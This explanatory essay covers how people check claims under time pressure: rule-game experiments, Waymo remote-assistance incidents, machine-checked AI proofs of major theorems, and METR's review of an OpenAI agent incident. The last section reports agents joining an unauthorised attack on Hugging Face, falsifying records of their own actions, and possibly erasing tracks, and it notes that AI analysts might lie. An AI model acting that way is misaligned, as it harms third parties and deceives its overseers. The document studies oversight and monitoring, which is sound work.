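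Players scored better without hints when there were only two rules (p = 0.03) and better with hints when there were nine (p = 0.019). These were tests for a difference in one direction only. Testing both directions would roughly double the p-values, so neither the harm from hints in the two-rule version nor the saving in time would meet the usual 5% threshold.

The players' comments afterwards fit the scores. Nine of the twelve players with nine rules called the hints very useful and said they mainly relied on them. Five of the twelve with four rules said they used the hints to confirm their own reasoning. Six of the eleven with two rules found the hints no use.

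### Trivial checks that take people too long

Each rule in the game required little more than comparing two ranks or looking up whether an agent had a task, which a computer can do in a tiny fraction of a second. The players lost fuel because they had to find the relevant rules on a sheet of paper, read the agent's properties and work out which rule overrode which. Only the rules differed between the versions, so the larger benefit of hints with nine rules is good evidence that reading and applying the rules was the difficult part. Even when arguments are P-demonstrable and each check needs very little computation, checking them can take too long for a person who has to act.

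A hint works much like a certificate because the player can check two reasons instead of searching nine rules. But players who mainly relied on the hints may not have checked them, and had no reason to, because the hints always matched what the agent was about to do and no agent ever made a false claim about its rank or task. The game therefore tested something close to completeness, but not soundness. Including a few false hints would have tested whether players with nine rules could still catch a lie.

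Groups of eleven or twelve people are also too small for a precise estimate of how much the hints help. The agents stood still while the player was thinking. Delay used up fuel, but no player ran out of time to decide, which can happen to a driver.

### Losing a dispute with the better reason

Everyone in Busy Barracks could see everyone else's properties, but *Agree to Disagree* (Raymond, Malencia and colleagues, 2021) simulated disputes in which each party knows only its own circumstances and may keep some private.

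In one example, two passengers, Belle and Cadence, both want a priority seat. Under their shared rules, the older person has the better claim unless the other has a more serious health condition. Belle says that she is 60 and may be older than Cadence. The comparison is a hypothesis, because Belle doesn't know Cadence's age. Cadence knows her own age, so she can check the hypothesis without asking anything further. If she is 65, she can reply with a verified fact, but only by revealing her age. She could instead ignore the question of age and disclose an illness, which gives Belle a new hypothesis to check.

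Each disclosure uses up part of a party's limited allowance. A party loses on the merits when it has no arguments left, but it must also concede when it has too little allowance left to disclose its answer, even if that answer would have won.

In the first simulations, 50 agents argued under random rulebooks, each with 50 arguments and about 400 attacks between those arguments. Each disclosure used between 1 and 20 units of an agent's allowance, which ranged from 0 to 59. The researchers repeated this with 1,900 rulebooks and compared four ways of choosing the next argument: at random, the one that used the least allowance, the one that attacked the most others, and the one that the fewest others attacked. With almost no allowance, all four did badly. With a large allowance, agents no longer had to concede while they still had an answer to give. In between, choosing the argument with the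 fewest attackers worked best because that argument is the most likely to end the dispute.

No matter how much the agents could disclose, some results still differed from the verdict they would have received with full information. Raymond and colleagues attribute this mainly to how they define the right verdict, which favours whoever defends the status quo when both sides have arguments that nobody can answer.

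A second simulation turned disclosure into time. Sixteen speedboats, eight from each end of a stretch of water 20 kilometres long, headed towards one another at up to 30 metres a second. A dispute began when two boats came within 1,000 metres. Sensitive facts took longer to clear for release, so the losing boat began to turn at a distance in metres of

$$r = 1000 - \frac{z}{60}\,(1000 - 100),$$

where $z$ is the cost of everything the two boats disclosed and 60 is their combined allowance.

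Two boats at full speed close the gap at 60 metres a second. If they use a third of the time allowed, the loser starts to turn at 700 metres, with almost 12 seconds left, but if they use all of it, the loser starts at 100 metres, with less than two seconds left. If the loser starts to turn any closer than that, the winner has to swerve as well.

Suppose a boat with an allowance of 30 units has used 8 to disclose its military rank and 15 to disclose a sensitive cargo. It has 7 units left, so it can't disclose a fire on board, which takes 10. In this rulebook a fire defeats nearly every other reason, yet the boat may have to give way to another boat with a much weaker claim.

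Boats that started with the argument that used the least of their allowance had the worst results on every measure, including how rough the ride was and how far they strayed from the paths they would have taken with full information. Strong arguments took up more of the allowance in this rulebook, so these boats used theirs on points that did not settle the dispute. Under the two methods based on which arguments attack which, boats almost never conceded while they still had an answer. By the same reasoning, a judge with time for only two questions should ask first about the exception that would decide the matter, even if it takes longer to check than a routine point.

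However, none of the boats in the simulation made false claims. A boat that falsely reported a fire would have won the right of way, and the simulation leaves no time for anyone to check the report.

### How many checks fit before a deadline

A judge who wants protection from false claims has to spend part of the available time on checking them. By the sampling rule for a single untrusted AI, $n$ random checks all miss with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the share of possible checks that would expose the false claim. Ten seconds at two seconds a check allows five checks. To keep the chance of missing a false claim to 5%, the judge needs

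$$(1-\varepsilon)^5 \le 0.05, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \varepsilon \ge 1 - 0.05^{1/5} \approx 0.45.$$

About 45% of the possible checks would have to expose the claim. More time lowers this share:

| Time before the decision | Checks at two seconds each | Share of checks that must expose a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1 | 95% |
| 10 seconds | 5 | 45% |
| 30 seconds | 15 | 18% |
| 2 minutes | 60 | 4.9% |
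| 1 hour | 1,800 | 0.17% |

A false claim can easily have far fewer weak points than a judge needs to catch it reliably in ten seconds. Small errors and delays also matter more when so few checks fit. If the judge carries out only 90% of checks correctly, the required share of weak points rises from 45% to 50%. If communicating with a remote reviewer adds half a second to each check, only four fit into ten seconds, and the required share rises to 53%.

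The judge does not need to sample if an opponent knows which fact is false and points it out, as in cross-examination. The dispute over the red light needed only two lookups because each vehicle immediately identified the point that refuted the other's claim. But the opponent has the same ten seconds to find that point. Other live disputes involve a single fact from the start, so there is nothing to sample, and the outcome depends on whether one answer is right.

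### A school bus in Austin

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is investigating one such case. According to its preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), an empty car operated by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, so state law required approaching drivers to stop and wait.

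The car's software sent Waymo's remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles passed the bus too. There was no crash, and the NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause.

The preliminary report doesn't give the time between question and answer, but the car was stationary and could have waited for the stop arms to fold in. The pressure to decide came from wanting to keep moving. The check was very simple, but the human oracle got it wrong. If each agent had an independent 10% chance of making this mistake, requiring two to agree before the car moved off would reduce the risk to 1%. That would double the work, and two people looking at the same unclear video may well make the same mistake.

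Companies describe such answers as advice that the vehicle need not follow. Interiano (2026), in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, told Senator Edward Markey that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can do so safely. If no one responds, a truck makes a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo described a similar arrangement in its reply to the same request, published with Interiano's. It said that the average time from question to answer, including the agent's review, is "a matter of seconds", and that the software usually resolves its question before the answer arrives.

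In February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty at a time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. This works if few cars need help at once. If a tenth of the fleet sent questions at the same moment and each answer took ten seconds, the last car would wait 50 seconds for its answer.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, argues that the school bus incident casts doubt on the assurance that vehicles ignore unsafe advice. It also criticises network delays, which average from 100 to at least 300 milliseconds one way at the companies that disclosed them. But when a person has to think about a question, the network accounts for little of the delay. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 9 metres during a 300-millisecond network delay, and 290 metres if the person takes ten seconds to answer.

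Even a quick human answer comes too late to prevent most collisions. At 17 miles an hour, a car covers 38 metres in five seconds. In a separate investigation, the NTSB describes a Waymo car that braked from that speed and struck a student, who reported minor injuries. After the impact, a remote agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. Waymo's reply to Markey says that avoiding collisions is the software's job and that the company doesn't design these requests to help with it.

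### Patrol cars and closed lanes in California

In November 2026, Waymo's cars came into conflict with people with authority over the road. According to the Associated Press's *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026), three of the cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles in San Francisco conducting a traffic break, in which officers slow or hold back all the traffic behind them. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, reports that an officer swerved in front of the car to slow it down.

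Under any sensible rulebook, the claim "a police officer is holding back this traffic" overrides the claim "this lane is free". The rule is easy to apply once somebody has established that the officer is holding back traffic. Most human drivers would understand this from the patrol car's lights and movements, but software has to recognise it from camera images and other sensor data. The officer could argue the point only by blocking the lane.

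California had already set time limits for communication between officials and operators of autonomous vehicles. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced these rules in April, some of which take effect later. Operators must respond to calls from police and other emergency workers within 30 seconds. When officials send an electronic order to clear an emergency area, the operator has two minutes to direct its cars to leave.

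These limits work better for a car stopped in the wrong place than for one moving quickly. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers about 870 metres in 30 seconds and 3.5 kilometres in two minutes, so it may reach the officer or the roadworks before anyone has answered the call. An electronic order helps more if officials send it before the cars arrive. The software can then look up whether the road is closed instead of working it out from cones and flashing lights, as long as someone has entered the closure correctly and in time.

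From 11 November, the California Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from every freeway in the state. The department called them an "imminent hazard" because they had repeatedly entered construction zones. Waymo replied that the incidents on Route 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and restricted its freeway service in other states while it evaluated the cars' performance.

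### Checks in advance, safe defaults and later audits

If there is too little time to check a claim during a dispute, someone can do the checking earlier or later, or the system can follow a default that is safe whoever is right, though each of these options shifts the burden elsewhere.

| Remedy | Who bears the cost | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in advance | The operator, through testing and later deployment | Tests miss a rare situation |
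| Safe default | Passengers and other road users, through delay | Stopping is dangerous, or somebody lifts the default by mistake |
| Later audit | Whoever the error has already harmed, and those who keep and review the records | The fault recurs before anyone has fixed it |

California requires 50,000 test miles for light vehicles in each of two phases, first with a safety driver and then without one. The operator must also prepare a structured safety case before commercial deployment. The mileage alone can establish little about rare faults. By the sampling rule, a fault that occurs once in a million miles has about a 5% chance of appearing in 50,000 miles. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week in February, so it would encounter such a fault about four times a week.

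Checks that target a known fault can do better, but they can also fail, as Waymo's experience with construction zones shows. The company paused its freeway service in May and filed a recall in June. According to Potter, the recall described more than a dozen incursions into closed work zones. Waymo resumed freeway rides later in the year. The DMV told KQED that the November incidents followed "prior restrictions and corrective actions" for similar ones on 18 May (*'Hazard to Public Safety'*, 2026).

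A safe default needs the least checking. In Busy Barracks, if waiting one turn is enough to clear a conflict, a player loses one unit of fuel by waiting and five by colliding. The player should then go ahead only if at least 80% sure of having priority. On a road, the best default depends on where the car is. Waiting behind a school bus delays a car by about a minute, but a car that stops in a fast lane becomes a hazard itself. Waymo has a tool that lets a specially trained agent move a stopped car onto the shoulder at two miles an hour, but by February it had used the tool only in training.

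Defaults can also reward false claims. If driverless cars always give way when in doubt, a driver can win the right of way by creating doubt. Two cautious vehicles may also both give way, as sometimes happened in the game when a player misread the rules. In the school bus case, the car stopped without human help but drove on after a single wrong word, which suggests requiring stronger evidence to lift a default than to apply it.

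Investigators who work afterwards don't have to decide within seconds, so they can replay video, question witnesses and repeat doubtful checks. In its reply to Markey, Waymo says it logs every exchange between a car and an agent, audits the logs regularly and immediately withdraws certification from agents who make mistakes. The DMV imposed its restriction five days after the traffic break incident. It could restrict the whole fleet based on a few incidents because it didn't have to settle each dispute on the road.

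Such a restriction hurts the operator and its customers. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that Waymo had offered freeway rides in five of its 13 operating areas and paused them in all five. But a slower response leaves other road users at risk for longer. Federal regulators began examining Waymo's conduct around school buses in October 2025, and the company recalled the software of 3,067 cars that December, a month before the incident in Austin.

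Outsiders also need to know a system's error rate. One wrong "No" in 100,000 answers would suggest very careful remote staff, while one in 50 would be alarming for a service that decides when cars may pass school buses. All seven companies that Markey's office questioned refused to disclose how often their remote staff step in, so the public can't calculate the rate from the mistakes that become public.

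## Records of real reviews of long AI work

AI systems now produce far more than anyone can read, so even a reviewer with weeks to spare may be unable to check their work. Two reviews in 2026 left detailed records of how people dealt with this. In one, mathematicians and programmers reviewed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in which a computer could check every step. In the other, outside investigators reviewed transcripts from a security incident at OpenAI without such a checker.

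### Seventeen million lines in a day

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI, Claude. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, notes that it consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean. There was no human-readable paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. At ten seconds a line, reading the Lean code would take more than 23 years of full-time work. A joint statement, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified the next day that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is the main library of mathematics written in Lean.)

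This was possible because a formal proof spells out every step. A small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier results by the rules of logic, and it rejects any step that doesn't, even if no person could have found the flaw. The query bounds for debate rely on an opponent who points the judge to the right place, but here a computer can check every step.

Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, started a series of checks on the day of the release. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) gives the state of each check that evening. A declaration is a single definition or theorem, and a thread is one of the many streams of computation a large server can run at once.

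| Program | What it checked | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's kernel | All 175,187 files, one by one | Accepted |
| lean4lean | All 175,187 files, one by one | Accepted, five of them only with a higher step limit |
| nanoda | The whole proof, exported as one file | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| con-leche | The whole proof, with 1,468,418 declarations | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
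| Lean's kernel | The whole proof, exported as one file | Still running on one thread |

With its default step limit, lean4lean was sound but incomplete. An older version of con-leche returned no verdict because it didn't support one type of definition in the proof.

A checker can also have bugs, which might let a false proof through. During 2026, AI models became very good at finding such bugs, including some in Lean's kernel. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, describes two attempts to build a safer checker. His first program had to justify each step in a simpler logical system, and the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. He then wrote con-leche, which comes with a proof that it can never accept a proof of a false statement. This proof only has to be done once, whereas the first program had to justify its steps on every run. Breitner had not seen any AI agent try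 to exploit a bug in Lean unless asked to.

### Whether the theorem says what people meant

A checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but people still have to decide whether that statement means what they intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, uses Fermat's Last Theorem as an example. The theorem says that $a^n + b^n = c^n$ has no solution in positive whole numbers when $n \ge 3$. Someone might write it in Lean for all "natural numbers", which in Lean include 0. The formal statement is then false, because $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, but the code still compiles.

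Anyone who tried to prove the statement would soon notice that mistake. A statement that is true but weaker than the intended one is more dangerous, because its proof will pass every check. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, some of them with Lean code. Buzzard reports that for about 38 of the 290 theorems with code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. The paper on Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, comes with code that proves only one of its corollaries. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main theorems, but a reader who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "checked" would be wrong about roughly one in eight of the theorems with code.

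The Riemann hypothesis is easier to get right because its formal statement is short and was already part of Mathlib, where experts had examined it. It concerns the zeta function $\zeta$, whose zeros control how the prime numbers are distributed:

$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\ldots\},\quad s\neq 1\ \Longrightarrow\ \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The function is zero at the negative even numbers, so the hypothesis leaves them out. The function has no value at $s = 1$, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere, so the statement excludes that point as well.

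Alpöge's code could still have proved something easier under the same name. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a separate file with Mathlib's statement and nothing from the proof, and two programs confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it exactly. Sutherland also compared the 8,322 Mathlib files used in the proof with the official ones, byte for byte, and listed the axioms on which the theorem depends. Without such a list, a dishonest prover could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and "prove" it in one line. Sutherland's list contained only Lean's three standard axioms.

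Compiling the code can be an obstacle too. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its 13 million lines of code on Fermat's Last Theorem, his computer ran out of memory. He declined to say anything about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. A judge without such a machine has to trust somebody who has one. This was not much of a concern for the Riemann hypothesis, since dozens of people reported compiling the code and getting the same exported proof.

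None of this explains why the Riemann hypothesis is true. On 25 November the GitHub user lsernau posted a much shorter Lean proof, of about 76,000 lines, in *grh-lean*. Rubinstein (2026) confirmed both versions in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*. At ten seconds a line, reading the shorter one would take about five weeks, and understanding the mathematics would take longer. The shorter version doesn't make the theorem more certain, but it leaves far less to read for people who want to understand the argument.

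Rubinstein is also writing an explanation in ordinary mathematical language with the help of three AI systems. By 22 November his draft had 265 pages. It derived the hypothesis from one main inequality and reduced that inequality to thirteen other claims, none of which it proved outright. A mathematician who trusted the checkers could accept the theorem the day after its release, but one who insisted on following the whole argument would still have had to withhold judgement.

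### Mistakes that expert readers missed

Formal checking can also show how well people reviewed earlier work. The classification of finite simple groups lists the building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry. About 100 mathematicians proved it in more than 500 articles totaling roughly 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's staff directed dozens of AI agents that translated the proof into 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

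Until recently, this would have taken far too much work. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, recalls that a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, on the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years and 500,000 lines, or about 12 lines an hour. Line counts are a poor measure of how much mathematics a proof contains, as the shortened Riemann proof shows, but the work required has fallen enormously. A judge can now ask for a machine-checkable certificate in cases where writing one would have been impractical a few years ago.

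The translation exposed errors in the published articles. Most were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions, but Axiom lists 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record that it had to resolve. The most serious concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, an important step in the classification. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean* (Cureton, Ilin and colleagues) reports a problem in a published argument for this theorem and uses a different route. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true even though the proof was wrong.

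Thirty-four deviations in 15,000 pages is about one every 440 pages, an impressively low rate for work on this scale. The deviations are still strong evidence that expert readers can leave a faulty argument in place for decades, even in a proof this famous. The count may be too low, since the agents had no reason to look for mistakes in passages the formal proof didn't need.

The formal version also has a weak point. Buzzard estimates that its final statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library, including definitions of most of the 26 sporadic groups, which belong to no infinite family. As of mid-November, he had not met anyone who claimed to have checked those definitions carefully. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right.

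That evidence reveals some mistakes better than others. If a definition left out a real sporadic group, the theorem would be false and no proof could exist, but if it let in extra groups, the theorem would be weaker and could still be proved. An expert who spent five minutes on each of the 5,600 lines could establish whether the definitions are correct in about twelve weeks, which is little compared with checking the proof by hand.

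### Six days and 1,300 transcripts

In July 2026, about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in an unauthorised attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let outsiders investigate how the agents had behaved, what they had been thinking, and whether they had worked together or tried to hide their actions. No program can answer such questions, and they would be hard even to state formally.

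*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the findings and method of a review by METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities and behaviour. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They spoke at length with nine OpenAI researchers and worked from about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged.

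Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). A person reading 250 words a minute would need 50 hours to read a transcript of just one million tokens, or about 750,000 words. Three people reading ten hours a day for six days would have finished fewer than four transcripts of that length.

The investigators therefore had agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, do most of the reading. These agents searched for patterns and picked out a small number of passages for people to inspect. METR estimates that it used about $400,000 of computing, or roughly $300 per transcript, although some of the computing was used for other analysis. OpenAI provided the computing for free, and METR took no payment.

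METR gives three reasons for doubting its AI analysts. First, they made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One analyst overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Second, the analysts tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, which could make its behaviour look more innocent than it was. Third, they might have lied. The analysts ran GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents in the attack, so the investigators were partly relying on a model to report on its own conduct. The investigators saw no sign of lying but weren't confident that they would have detected it.

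Asking a second analyst was not a reliable remedy. In one case, the first analyst failed to make clear that an agent had acted deceptively. When the investigators had a second analyst review the same behaviour, it suggested that the first may have made the behaviour sound too worrying. Two copies of one model can easily share a bias, whereas the checkers of the Riemann proof were unlikely to share a bug because they were separate programs, some in different programming languages.

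The people who checked the analysts' work also had trouble following it. The analysts wrote well over a thousand pages, which were often hard to understand, and they often didn't highlight their most important findings. METR believes a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the analysts' errors. But there wasn't enough time, and METR thinks an investigation like this one would have been completely infeasible without AI.

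In more than 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified the record of some of their own actions. All the cases METR found were small experiments and easy to spot. A theorem about debate assumes that the judge sees genuine evidence, but here the agents under investigation had written part of the evidence, and some had tried to change it.

The transcripts included the agents' written reasoning, which helped METR study their motives. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning, which leaves reviewers less to check.

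### Which findings a sample can support

Some of METR's conclusions are much better supported than others, and the sampling rule explains why. To find out how much of the activity its transcripts covered, METR picked 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it. It concluded that agents in its collection wrote well over 95% of the messages. A sample of 100 is large enough to support this, since it would almost certainly include some messages from outside the collection if they made up 5% of the total.

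The claim that no agent erased its tracks is much harder to support, because a random sample would probably miss a single exception. A complete erasure might also leave no evidence in any transcript. METR found no successful case but says it can't rule one out.

Nobody knows how many errors the review missed. METR had no answer key, unlike researchers who run controlled tests of judges, so it could list only the analysts' mistakes that somebody had noticed.

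Two independent reviews of the same material would make it possible to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose one reviewer finds 20 errors, another finds 15, and 10 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found half of the errors the first one found, so 15 is probably about half of the total. That suggests a total of about 30 errors, of which the two reviewers found 25 and missed about 5. The estimate will be too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, because their lists will then overlap too much. Two teams using the same model would have this problem. A better test would be to plant false statements in some of the analysts' reports and count how many the investigators caught.

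### Overseeing agents while they work

METR started work more than two weeks after the attack, when it was too late to prevent any harm. A reviewer who is present while agents work has more options. In July 2026 the research institute Data & Society published *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), a study of how people oversee agents, based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory. It distinguishes three practices: auditing the work afterwards, monitoring it in real time, and steering it.

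Each practice uses the reviewer's time differently. Suppose an agent prepares data for an experiment and drops 40 samples that it considers faulty. An auditor can examine all 40 without hurrying, but may have to repeat weeks of analysis if the agent was wrong. Someone monitoring the agent could stop it before any analysis began, but would have to notice one action among thousands. A researcher who steers the agent could tell it to ask before it drops anything. That takes less attention, but it works only if the researcher foresees the problem and the agent follows the instruction.

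Passi and Singh warn that an agent's actions can drift from what its user wanted, and that the results may include altered data, deleted files and wasted resources. Agents work fast and across many systems, so a small mistake can spread before anyone reacts. Fieldwork in one laboratory is a good way to learn what people do about this, but it can't establish how often they catch a mistake, because that would require knowing about the mistakes they missed.

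In *The Oversight Fallacy*, a talk on the same subject, Singh argues that institutions should not leave oversight to the individual user, and that reviewers need training, a right to audit, and real authority to pause, redirect or contest an agent's work. METR had no right to audit OpenAI. OpenAI invited it and chose which dates the investigation covered. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the attack. After METR pointed out that this collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the investigators back and gave them a set of 1,196.
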